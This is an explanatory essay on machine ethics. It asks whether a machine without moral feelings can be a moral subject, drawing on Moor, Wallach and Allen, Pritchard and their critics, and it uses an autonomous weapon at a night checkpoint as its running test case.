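# Can a machine without moral feelings be a moral subject? Autonomous weapons and the limits of teaching robots right from wrong

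## What is a moral subject, and why are autonomous weapons the test case?

Machine ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with robots and programs whose choices can help or harm people. On the practical side, engineers want to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do, which writers in the field call artificial moral agents (AMAs). The rest of the field concerns what such a machine would be. When a car hits a cyclist, people blame the driver, not the car. A moral subject is a being that, like the driver, is rightly answerable for its acts. Acceptable behavior alone does not make something a moral subject.

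Could a machine be a moral subject? In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen described how engineers might teach robots right from wrong. They aimed for what they called functional morality, a machine's ability to assess and respond to moral considerations, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher Michael Pritchard replied in 2012 that moral life also involves feelings, which such a machine would lack. The dispute matters most for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but several of its terms have more than one meaning, so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other.

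### Agents, patients and subjects

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, because people can wrong it by hurting it, but nobody blames it for crying at night. It is less clear whether anything is an agent without being a patient. Some philosophers count corporations as moral agents, though few people think a company has feelings. A machine that acted for moral reasons and felt nothing would be a clearer example, because a corporation has conscious people in it.

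Philosophers define "moral agent" in different ways, and *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) compares several of their definitions. Haksar's covers beings whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and it refers to duties, accountability, praise and blame without settling whether an agent needs all of them. Watson's covers beings that can act competently in moral matters, govern themselves and answer to others. Semler's own moral agent is "a genuine source of moral action", roughly one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible. These criteria don't always occur together. A program that allots donor kidneys might act competently in a moral matter without anyone supposing that it has duties. A drunk driver is a very poor judge of what to do but is still to blame. So a person who calls a robot a moral agent may mean that it dependably sorts right from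 wrong, or that people may fairly blame it, and evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the other.

"Moral subject" also has a weaker sense. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Mark Rowlands (2012) applied the term to any being that is at least sometimes motivated by moral considerations. He argued that some animals qualify because they act on emotions with a moral content. He does not hold them responsible for what they do, and in an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, he dismissed the medieval practice of putting animals on trial as silly. In the stronger sense used here, a moral subject must also be answerable for its actions, so Rowlands's animals do not qualify. They are still a useful contrast with machines. On his account, a dog that comforts a crying child would have moral feelings without being responsible for what it does, and the question about machines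 is whether the reverse is possible.

Philosophers can describe some of the abilities behind moral action without mentioning feeling. One is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognize reasons and change what one does in light of them. Another is a grasp of the moral/conventional distinction. Hitting a classmate is wrong even if the teacher allows it, while coming to school in pajamas is wrong only because a rule forbids it. Semler thinks that having moral concepts plausibly requires being able to tell these two kinds of wrong apart, along with much else.

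### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines by how much of the moral work the machine itself does.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation does good or harm, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the use of exploited children as riders. A land mine would also qualify.

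An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. For example, cockpit alarms warn pilots that the ground or another aircraft is close, and cash machines pay out the right amount. The designers do all the moral weighing beforehand. Moor describes this as built-in virtue, and he also allows for built-in vice, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

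An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to injure human beings or let them come to harm. Moor did not think the laws would work, since a robot that took the first one seriously might roam the world preventing harm, or wreck its owner's plans because they involved some risk. He thought that an explicit ethical agent could act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. The distinction goes back to Kant. His example is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because cheating is bad for business, and so does what duty requires, but not out of duty.

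A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments too, and has the features that people ordinarily attribute to each other: consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor advised engineers to aim at explicit agents and leave the question of full agents for later. Consciousness did not seem necessary to him for doing ethics, which he compared to playing chess. A chess program plays well without being aware of anything, because it receives the information it needs and processes it properly. The strength of this comparison depends on how closely morality resembles chess. Only the moves matter in chess, but Pritchard and his allies dispute that only the choices matter in morality.

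Moor also distinguished how well a machine decides from whether people should let it decide. A robot might be an excellent judge of what someone should have for dinner, but that person could still reasonably prefer to choose for herself.

### Moral sentiments and consciousness

Moral sentiments are feelings that respond to the good and harm done to people. They include sympathy and compassion, guilt and remorse over one's own actions, and indignation at other people's. Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgment or moral motivation depends on feeling.

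People rarely distinguish empathy, sympathy and compassion in everyday speech, but the differences matter when the subject is a machine. Empathy is coming to feel something like another person's state of mind, or working out what that state is. It does not require goodwill, since a con artist may be very good at working out what other people think and feel. Sympathy is concern for someone because of how things are going for them, and a person can sympathize with a bereaved neighbor without feeling any grief. Compassion is sympathy for someone who is suffering, together with a wish to relieve that suffering. David Hume and Adam Smith, however, used "sympathy" for much of what people now call empathy.

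Moor suggested that a robot without emotions might manage with a theory of human needs, a sort of database that includes the outward signs to look for. It could then infer that someone was afraid without having felt fear itself. This would let the robot work out what others feel, which is one part of empathy, but it would not give the robot sympathy or compassion unless concern for others is just a standing disposition to help them, which is contested.

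Consciousness also has several senses. Phenomenal consciousness is having any experience at all. Sentience is narrower: the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a square, to use Semler's example, is an experience that feels neither good nor bad. She separates both from access consciousness, in which information is available for memory and reasoning but no feeling is involved. Philosophers illustrate the gap with an imaginary "zombie" that functions just like a human but experiences nothing. It would scream and snatch its hand from a hot stove without feeling any pain.

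Guilt is painful, so a being that feels guilt is sentient. But a sentient being doesn't necessarily feel guilt. A mouse, for example, may well feel pain but has probably never felt guilty. So even if engineers could build a conscious machine, it might have no moral sentiments.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) explained the idea in terms of the operator's role. The operator of an in-the-loop weapon decides in real time whether to strike, while the operator of an on-the-loop weapon stands by and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon has no operator once deployed, although a person programmed its mission beforehand. Leveringhaus also distinguished autonomous systems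 from automated ones, though he granted that the boundary is fluid. An autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings and may learn from experience, which makes it harder to predict. An officer who sends one out to destroy enemy tanks knows that it is programmed to attack only tanks, but can hardly foresee which tank it will attack, or where or when.

Governments needed more than ten years of talks to agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. A group of government experts meeting under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons adopted one on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on the legal blog EJIL: Talk! The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Just before the adoption, the chair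 explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind, according to a UN transcript. He also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but that the description applies if they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack.

No binding rules have followed. In November 2026 the treaty's members extended the talks to 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists quoted in the article believe that armed forces in a few conflicts have already made limited use of drones that strike independently.

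Other machines also make choices on which lives depend. Moor imagined a robot that distributes relief after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. Autonomous weapons differ in two ways. First, they are built to kill, so when one mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the civilian dies before anyone can correct the mistake. Second, no person makes the final choice. A doctor who reads a program's advice can feel uneasy and ignore it. The officer who programmed an autonomous weapon may be deeply compassionate, but chose a category of target hours earlier, with nobody in view. If moral feeling matters at the moment of killing, no person is there to feel it. A wrongful killing might also leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one fairly bears responsibility although someone should.

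Diplomats have in effect taken a position on whether a machine can be a moral subject. In *Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a line in the draft under discussion that March, which said that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. States that accept the line treat a weapon as something other than a moral subject. That is a sensible rule for holding commanders responsible, but it gives no reason why a machine could not be a moral subject.

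Weapons aimed at people are the hardest case because, while a tank or warship is military by nature, a person may be a civilian, or a fighter who is wounded or has just begun to surrender. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the laws of war. It asked states to prohibit such weapons, which the draft they were considering did not do. Leveringhaus judged in 2022 that machines could reliably tell humans from objects but could not accurately tell combatants from non-combatants. He still thought philosophers should imagine a weapon without this defect, because otherwise they would learn only that inaccurate weapons are bad, which is equally true of weapons that aren't autonomous.

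### The checkpoint

Suppose soldiers are guarding a checkpoint on a country road at night. A person carrying a long object walks toward it and does not stop when the soldiers shout an order to halt. The object could be a rifle, a spade or a crutch. The person could be an attacker, but could also be deaf, drunk or unable to understand the order. Whoever is on guard has a few seconds to decide and may fire only on an attacker.

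A frightened soldier knows that it is wrong to shoot a harmless stranger, but he also wants to live, and fear may make him mistake a spade for a rifle before he has had time to think. A compassionate soldier thinks the stranger may be lost. She may shout once more and wait a second longer than the frightened man would, which could save the stranger's life or get her comrades killed. A machine compares the shape and movement on its sensors with a target profile, estimates the chance of an attack and applies its instructions. It feels no fear for itself or pity for the person on the road. It is an autonomous weapon in the sense that the chair described, because its makers specified a class of targets and left it to determine whether this person belongs to that class.

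If all three hold their fire and the stranger turns out to be a farmer with a spade, he goes home in each case. He is the moral patient whoever stands guard. It is unclear, though, whether the machine spared him as the compassionate soldier did, or only failed to shoot. If all three fire, the soldiers can feel remorse and a court can try them, while the machine can record an error and engineers can correct it.

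If the machine makes more or fewer mistakes than the soldiers, much of the argument will be about error rates. Leveringhaus recommended considering an idealized weapon that is exactly as accurate as the best soldiers. The argument can then be about the machine's lack of feeling.

Those who side with Wallach and Allen claim that a machine is a moral agent of some kind if it can tell right from wrong well enough and act accordingly, even if it feels nothing. Pritchard's supporters claim that anything unable to feel emotions such as sympathy, compassion and guilt is not a moral subject, however well it chooses.

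## How did Wallach and Allen propose to teach robots right from wrong?

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral Machines*, began with the worry that computers were already regulating power grids, monitoring financial transactions and making medical diagnoses without any explicit moral reasoning. They called such software "ethically blind". They predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe within a few years, as the philosopher Tony Beavers (2009) noted in his review of the book.

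Allen had run into a harmless version of the problem, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes. He drove from Texas to California and, near the Pacific coast, tried to pay for fuel with a credit card. The card company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases along the way, and flagged his account. Allen telephoned the company, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. Allen, Wallach and Smit asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

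### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen placed machines on two dimensions. The first is autonomy, or what a machine can do without a person overseeing it. The second is sensitivity to moral considerations, or how much morally relevant information it can take in and use. Yale Scientific gives a hammer as an example of something with neither. A thermostat has a little of both, because it can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace, but it is sensitive only to heat.

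A machine can be sensitive to moral considerations but have little autonomy, or the reverse. According to Formosa and Ryan in *Making Moral Machines*, MedEthEx, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, can advise doctors on how to weigh a patient's privacy against the duty of care. It has little autonomy because it only gives advice. A gun turret that fires at anything warm and moving would have plenty of autonomy but could not tell a soldier from an animal.

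As machines gain on both dimensions, they move from operational morality to functional morality, and perhaps eventually to full moral agency. Allen explained these steps in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*. With operational morality, the designers decide beforehand what the machine should do, which works if the machine has few options and its surroundings are fairly predictable. With functional morality, the machine can itself, to some extent, detect what matters morally and choose accordingly. Full moral agency is what humans have, and the book lists consciousness, understanding and free will as its ingredients. The steps roughly match Moor's implicit, explicit and full ethical agents, although Allen did not intend sharp lines between them.

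Engineers have to go beyond operational morality when they can no longer predict what their machines will do. Hundreds of people in different companies may each build part of one system, and Allen and colleagues pointed out that perhaps none of them understands how the whole system will respond to something new. The checkpoint gun's designers would have this problem too. They could program it to recognize rifles, spades and crutches, but sooner or later somebody would approach with an object they hadn't planned for, such as a rolled-up carpet.

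### Acting as if

A machine with functional morality might still not be a moral subject. Allen and colleagues deliberately put that question off. They saw the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents".

Their main reason was that people need protection whatever the answer turns out to be. An autonomous system that does harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that doesn't help the people it injures. They also disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they thought engineers could proceed either way, without waiting for philosophers to agree on a moral theory. Allen said that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train.

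In their book, Wallach and Allen wrote that, for the practical issues of designing AMAs, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter", a line that Beavers quotes. Because the claim is limited to those issues, it does not deny that feelings have anything to do with morality. They came closer to a philosophical claim when they suggested that human consciousness evolved as a solution to specific challenges, and that there might be other solutions. Beavers took this to mean that there may be more than one way to be a moral agent. The evolutionary point alone does not show this. Birds and aircraft both really fly, though in different ways, because flying is moving through the air without falling. Allen and colleagues had put off the question of whether moral agency likewise consists only in what an agent manages to do.

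To assess whether such a machine had succeeded, Allen and two other colleagues had suggested a Moral Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. The machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than expected by chance. Allen and his colleagues saw that this standard might be too low, since humans often behave badly. A machine might also fail because it behaves better than humans do. For example, the judge might identify a checkpoint gun because it never shot a harmless stranger.

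### Top-down: programming a theory

In a top-down design, engineers choose a moral theory or a set of rules and work out what a computer would need to follow it. The theory might be utilitarianism, which favors whatever does the most good overall, or Kant's ethics, in which people should act only on principles that everyone could follow. The rules might be the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws. The program receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and ranks the actions from most to least acceptable.

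Suppose the checkpoint machine estimates a 40 percent chance of an attack, and an attacker who gets through will kill four soldiers. Holding fire then leads to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 deaths on average. Firing kills one person, whether or not the stranger is an attacker. A utilitarian program that counts every life equally will therefore fire, as it would at any probability above one in four. A program that gives priority to the duty not to kill innocent people may well hold fire, because the stranger is more likely to be harmless than not. The two programs can therefore reach opposite decisions even when both work as their designers intended.

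Neither theory supplies the figure of 40 percent, and to estimate it the machine needs to know a great deal about how attackers and farmers behave at night. The utilitarian program should also count later consequences, such as whether the dead man's village will turn against the soldiers and what it will then do. No machine could gather and process all the information the theory requires, a problem Allen called a "computational black hole," and this machine has only a few seconds.

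A simple rule such as "Fire only on an attacker" avoids these calculations, but it is hard to apply to someone who ignores an order and carries a long object. Allen and colleagues explained that engineers can make a rule a hard constraint, which the machine must never break, or a soft one, which can give way to other goals. If the rule is hard and the machine can never identify an attacker with complete certainty, it never fires and so can't defend its post. If the rule is soft, someone has to choose how far it should give way. Rules can also conflict. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach took an example from Asimov's stories, in which a robot must obey humans, but two humans may give it opposite orders.

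Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theories are unworkable for real-time decisions. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who had tried to build virtuous robots for virtual games, thought they had given up too soon. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he described work by the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya on runaway-train cases. Most people would divert a train from five workers onto a track where it would kill one, but few would push a large man off a bridge to stop the train. These judgments fit the principle of double effect, roughly that one may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a program that applies the principle and can produce understandable reasons for its choices.

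Allen agreed that explicit rules make a decision easier to explain, and *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* adds that they make the machine's behavior easier to predict. But in the train cases, everyone knows how many people are on each track and what will happen to them. At the checkpoint, the hard part is finding out who is on the road, and the principle of double effect doesn't help with that.

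### Bottom-up: learning from experience

In a bottom-up design, the machine learns to behave well without engineers writing moral rules for it. The engineers can let it try different actions in many situations and reward it when it behaves well. They can instead imitate natural selection by running many versions of a program, keeping those that behave best, and making variants of them. They could also train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on moral judgments collected from experts or the public. Wallach hoped that theories of how children learn right from wrong would inspire further methods.

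This training produces dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. The system does not derive its verdicts from a stated principle. Allen saw flexibility as the approach's strength, since a trained system can use limited information to deal with situations that nobody described to it.

To train the checkpoint machine, engineers might show it thousands of recorded or simulated approaches, each labeled with what the person turned out to be. It might learn that attackers tend to avoid the light, or that people with crutches walk unevenly. But if everyone who ignored a shouted order in the training examples was an attacker, the machine would learn to shoot deaf people. The engineers might not notice until it did so, because the lesson would not appear as a rule they could read. Allen said the main drawback of complex learning systems is that it is often unclear why they did what they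 did.

The bottom-up approach also requires engineers to choose values. They have to decide how heavily to penalize the machine for killing a farmer and for letting an attacker through. If they make the second penalty four times the first, they have reintroduced something close to utilitarian arithmetic in a less visible form.

Wallach and Allen also worried that a machine that evolved its moral capacities in a simulation might not cope with the physical world. Parents and teachers bring up children with mixed results, so Allen and colleagues wondered how reliable a similar upbringing would be for machines. In 2009, Wallach judged that learning algorithms could not match even the learning of very young children. The language models of 2026 have made that judgment out of date, but the worry about opacity remains.

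### Hybrid: training with second thoughts

Wallach and Allen recommended combining the two approaches, since each might make up for the other's failings. They took their model from Aristotle, who thought that people become good by practice. A brave or honest person has acquired good habits and can also reflect on them.

The hybrid machine, as Allen described it, likewise has two parts. A reactive layer, trained from the bottom up, produces decent first responses, and a second process checks the results against top-down principles. If the machine learns that it harmed someone or violated their rights, it retrains its reactions or revises its principles. The two parts often work at different speeds. Allen said "Shoot first, ask questions later" was the wrong slogan because an agent can ask some questions before acting. It has to return to the rest afterwards, in the hope of responding better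 next time.

He thought rules alone could not produce the flexibility people want from a robot. A rule against borrowing tools without asking is sensible, but borrowing a crowbar without asking can be acceptable or even obligatory if someone is trapped and its owner is away.

At the checkpoint, the trained layer reacts to the stranger's movements. In the seconds available, the second process can check whether the machine has any evidence of an attack beyond the long object and the failure to stop. If not, the machine might flash a light and wait. If it fires anyway and kills a man who turns out to be a deaf farmer, it should then detect that it broke its principle and retrain itself to give less weight to silence after a shouted order, so that it is less likely to shoot another deaf person.

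The first one is dead, however, and the machine improves only if somebody tells it who he was. In a war, often nobody will know. An army that records every person killed at a checkpoint as an attacker would teach its machine that every killing was correct. Human soldiers can deceive themselves in the same way, but a soldier who walks over to the body may see the spade and realize the mistake.

Allen called self-correction of this kind a very hard problem, and perhaps the point at which the project becomes science fiction. In their book, Wallach and Allen favored starting from LIDA, a computer model of human cognition, because it builds moral sensitivity and reasoning out of more general components for perception, emotion and decision. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a rival architecture for weapons that also adjusts itself after mistakes but treats the laws of war as fixed. Allen thought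 this was possible only because Arkin assumed a well-defined battlefield and enemies whom the robot could identify.

### Emotions, empathy and embodiment

Wallach complained that philosophers put too much stress on moral reasoning, and he and Allen did not treat morality as a matter of calculation. He wrote that much moral decision-making also requires what he called supra-rational faculties, meaning mental abilities beyond reasoning. He listed emotions, consciousness, social acumen and embodiment in an environment.

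The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome thought that emotions corrupt moral judgment, while Hume thought that moral sentiments move people to act. Allen and colleagues illustrated this disagreement with *Star Trek*. The unemotional Spock sacrifices himself because the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, and then his friends risk their lives for him out of loyalty. Allen and colleagues did not decide which was the higher morality. But they cited research suggesting that rational behavior depends on emotional input, and they allowed that it might be essential to cultivate "the right feelings, sentiments, and virtues". They thought the only way to find out how close a machine could come to ethical behavior without these was to try to build artificial moral agents.

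Emotions also help people learn from what they have done. Allen said that pride, regret and shame can strengthen or weaken a disposition, although a reasoned decision to live up to a principle can do so too. In the hybrid machine, retraining has to strengthen or weaken dispositions instead. A soldier who shot a farmer may hesitate next time because the memory is painful, whereas the machine hesitates because its settings have changed. Allen's account leaves open whether the machine's hesitation lacks anything of moral importance.

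Allen was both hopeful and wary about empathy in robots. He discussed Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that reacted to people's expressions with expressions of its own. If such a robot looks sad when a person looks sad, the person may assume that it has more empathy than it does, which is dangerous if the robot cannot help with whatever is wrong. But a robot with functional morality has to detect people's emotions. If it makes someone angry or sad, it should reconsider what it is doing, though it shouldn't always give way, just as a nurse does not stop cleaning a wound because the patient is cross. Wallach added that a robot needs a theory of mind, an understanding that other people's beliefs and desires differ from its own.

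This is the part of empathy that involves working out how others feel. Wallach asked whether robots would need simulated emotions, and he wrote about functional skills that people associate with awareness. The compassionate soldier at the checkpoint waits one second longer because she cares what happens to the stranger. A robot built on Wallach's plan might wait because it detected signs of confusion in the stranger's movements, or because a timer delayed it.

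Allen thought that moral agents need "embodied dispositions", ready tendencies to react in acceptable ways, partly because nobody has time to compute all the consequences of an action before acting. He noted that much ordinary human decency does not come from explicit reasoning. He had also worked on animal minds, and dogs interested him because they cooperate so well with people. He thought engineers could study which human signals dogs attend to and design robots to use the same ones.

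Wallach granted that something essential to human moral decisions might be impossible to simulate. He knew that some theorists thought robots could never really make moral decisions because they have no conscience, moral feelings, free will or awareness. Even if those theorists were right, he answered, engineers would still have to build some moral decision-making into robots to stop them from harming people. His emphasis later shifted. In a chapter also titled *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor criticized a common approach to making advanced AI share human values for relying on concepts such as utility functions and agent preferences, which in their view have no ethical significance in themselves.

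### Why copy people, and why let the machine decide alone?

Danielson thought the general framework of *Moral Machines* excellent but questioned two of its assumptions. He asked why artificial moral agents should be modeled on human morality. Human ethics has to cover everything from table manners to war, whereas a robot with one job could manage with a much narrower code. Human ethics also treats all moral agents as equals, but robots are not people's equals. A soldier who shoots at an apparent attacker can appeal to self-defense, but a robot can't because it is expendable. People already have moral relations with lesser agents such as dogs, which can follow some rules under some temptations, and their owners remain responsible for them. He expected this experience to be more useful than the full human model for the foreseeable future.

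A machine guarding the checkpoint alone has no life to lose and no soldier beside it to protect, so it can wait until the stranger actually shoots instead of firing first in self-defense. It would then be safer for farmers than either the frightened soldier or the compassionate one. A machine that copied a good soldier's judgment would lose this advantage.

Wallach and Allen were less attached to copying humans than the objection suggests. Wallach wrote that robots need not simulate human moral decision-making, as long as they are sensitive to the considerations behind human choices. He and Allen also saw nothing wrong with architectures that owe little to human psychology, although they chose to concentrate on one that draws on it. Their choice makes most sense for robots that move among people all day and meet all kinds of situations. For a machine with one job, Danielson's argument is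 stronger.

Danielson also asked why the machine must be autonomous. Engineers often suggest that a robot in difficulty should stop and wait for a person, and Wallach and Allen wondered whether such a robot would be autonomous enough. Danielson replied that we should ask instead whether it would do its job well. An elevator is in effect a robot train, but it needs no rule for choosing whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots can do delicate and dangerous work because a surgeon controls them in real time. Designers who start by assuming autonomy may overlook solutions like these.

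He thought military robots could be an exception because of an argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Armed forces planned to have small groups of soldiers deploy large numbers of robots, which would make human oversight impossible. The robots would therefore need to be moral agents. Sparrow doubted that anyone could build such agents in time, so he called for a ban.

Wallach and Allen could accept much of this. Allen and colleagues had written that if artificial moral agents (AMAs) proved to have clear limits, people would have to stop relying on autonomous systems and return to more human intervention. Wallach argued that either engineers must build moral decision-making into autonomous robots or society must stop developing such robots for an ever-wider range of activities, including use as weapons. The case for AMAs therefore depends on a decision to let machines act alone, and it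 does not justify that decision.

### Should anyone build them?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents (AMAs) and found all of them inadequate. To the claim that AMAs are inevitable, they replied that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator decides what to do. Similarly, nobody asks a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics, though it needs to be reliable.

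Critics answered the claim that moral machines would prevent harm by arguing that safe machines would be enough. Manufacturers put guards on lawn mowers and sensors on elevator doors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centers. If machine ethicists only want robots that do not hurt anyone, the critics argued, they should call them safe robots. In their view, the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them. Allen had expected the opposite. He hoped the phrase "artificial moral agent" would jar people and make them wary of overestimating the machine. Neither side offered evidence about how users react.

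Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were also unconvinced by the argument from complexity, which holds that machines need moral competence because nobody can predict what they will do. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, made moves that its designers could not predict, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. They also noted that some philosophers consider moral emotions a necessary part of moral judgment. If so, artificial moral agents would need emotions, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins saw no sign that machines would soon have them. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

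Formosa and Ryan agreed that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they argued that safety does not always settle what a robot should do. A robot may have to choose between one person's safety and another's, as a triage robot does when there is too little medicine. A robot that is merely safe would not push anyone into a river, but it would not rescue someone who fell in either. Safety may also conflict with something else that matters, as when a competent patient refuses her medication. If no person can make the decision in time, the machine has to make a moral judgment. Their favorite example was a self-driving car in an emergency, which cannot ask its passenger whom to hit.

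Formosa and Ryan's argument works well against the claim that safety is always enough. At the checkpoint, a longer wait is safer for the stranger but may be more dangerous for the soldiers, so asking for a "safe" machine leaves open whom it should protect. But the argument also requires that no person can decide in time, and the checkpoint differs from the car in this respect. Human soldiers have always guarded roads, and they decide within the same few seconds. If no human is there to decide, it is because an army chose to send a machine. Formosa and Ryan did not extend their argument to such cases. They thought concerns about military robots were a reason either to ban machines designed to kill people or to think very carefully before deploying them.

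Wallach and Allen doubted that good decisions require emotions just because humans need emotions to decide well. Emotions may be excellent shortcuts and motives for people, but they can also mislead, and a machine might decide just as well by other means. This is plausible if a good decision is simply one with the right outcome for the right stated reasons. Someone who thinks that deciding well includes caring about the stranger would reject that definition.

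### Would ethical robots be better without emotions?

Eight machine ethicists and commentators also replied, individually or with a co-author, in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). The roboticist Alan Winfield thought it premature to talk of halting commercial development, because there was none in 2019 and the only explicitly ethical robots were a few laboratory prototypes. He was skeptical about using such robots in the real world, partly because he and a colleague had turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code.

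The Andersons took the firmest position on emotions, arguing that ethical robots should not have any. They reasoned that people get carried away by their emotions and behave badly, so it is better to follow an ethical principle. They thought such robots must still recognize the feelings of people around them and respond properly. They also thought it wrong to fool vulnerable people, such as young children, into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

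The Andersons' argument is strong against some emotions. Fear may lead the soldier at the checkpoint to kill a farmer, and a machine without fear would not make that mistake for that reason. But compassion makes another soldier look again. Fear and anger lead people astray, but it doesn't follow that compassion does, or that an agent with none of these emotions is better than one with only compassion. The agent without emotions might be better if compassion also distorts judgment, for example by leading a soldier to favor the person she can see over comrades asleep in the tent behind her. The Andersons would have to show separately for each emotion that it distorts judgment.

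Wallach and Allen did not claim that their robots would be moral subjects. They thought such machines lack the qualities that allow people to hold humans responsible, and they considered this an advantage because they wanted machines that could not act unethically and humans who would take the blame. They also held that machines should not act autonomously in domains where there is no consensus on what is right. As long as ethicists disagree about whether to shoot a stranger who is 40 percent likely to be an attacker, this limit rules out using an autonomous machine at the checkpoint.

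## What does Pritchard say a moral machine would lack?

Wallach and Allen thought engineers could make progress toward full moral agency in machines even if they never reached it. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, asked about the machines that would be only partway there. Adults carry heavy responsibilities, so people take children's moral development seriously and hope that they will eventually become full moral agents. Pritchard thought Wallach and Allen had not asked whether anyone could give a comparable account of a machine's development and moral education.

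Wallach had looked to childhood for training methods, but Pritchard also asks how to treat an agent that is unfinished. A six-year-old who hits her brother gets a scolding and an explanation, while a sixteen-year-old who does the same gets a much harsher response. The philosopher Alexander Carty argues that human emotions are fine-grained enough to reflect such differences as children gradually become partly responsible for what they do. People have no such habits with machines. If a half-trained autonomous gun at a checkpoint shoots a farmer, it is unclear whether people should resent it slightly, as they would a careless teenager, or not at all, as with a faulty boiler.

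Pritchard also took artificial moral agents to be machines that people could hold morally accountable. Functional morality doesn't require this, and Wallach and Allen wanted humans to take the blame. A machine that only has to behave acceptably may not need anything like a childhood. But anyone who hopes that machines will one day become moral subjects will find Pritchard's question much harder to avoid.

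### How much of the case rests on feeling?

The abstract of Pritchard's essay does not mention sympathy, compassion or any other feeling, but his work on children connects morality with feeling. In *On Becoming Responsible* (1991), he rejected the idea that moral development begins in self-interest, citing evidence of empathy in very young children. According to his university library's description, he held that self-interest and empathy are both innate and equally essential to an individual's morality. Three decades later, *The Importance of Sentiment in Promoting Reasonableness in Children* (Pritchard, 2022) drew on the Scottish philosophers Thomas Reid, Adam Smith and David Hume to explain how children learn to mix sentiment with reason.

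In Pritchard's account, reason matters as much as feeling. He held discussions with schoolchildren, who proved good at noticing fine distinctions in ethical dilemmas. Publishers Weekly, reviewing his book *Reasonable Children*, thought this contradicted the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who had supposed that children were more limited. Pritchard was also writing about human beings, and the fact that human morality grows partly out of empathy does not show that every possible morality must.

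So the claim that a machine without sympathy could not be a moral subject is a reconstruction, which joins Pritchard's question about machines to his views on children. The argument would go like this:

1. Human beings become full moral agents through a development that starts from empathy as well as self-interest and continues with education by other people.
2. Machines have no empathy to start from, and their training is not a comparable education.
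3. Nothing is a full moral agent unless it has gone through this development or a comparable one.
4. Therefore no machine is a full moral agent.

The claim about human beings is plausible, though people who grow up with little empathy are a test of it. The claim about machines was easier to defend in 2012 than it is now, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents* takes a middle position on machines. In humans, a sense of responsibility develops as the brain matures and as people come to understand and trust each other. Machines have limited senses and few relationships, but according to the paper, engineers can still give them some sense of morality and improve it by ordinary training.

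The weakest claim is that a full moral agent must have gone through such a development. People acquire moral understanding through childhood, but it does not follow that nobody could have it without one. Similarly, someone who woke up one morning able to swim would be a swimmer despite never having learned.

### Does it matter how an agent acquired its morality?

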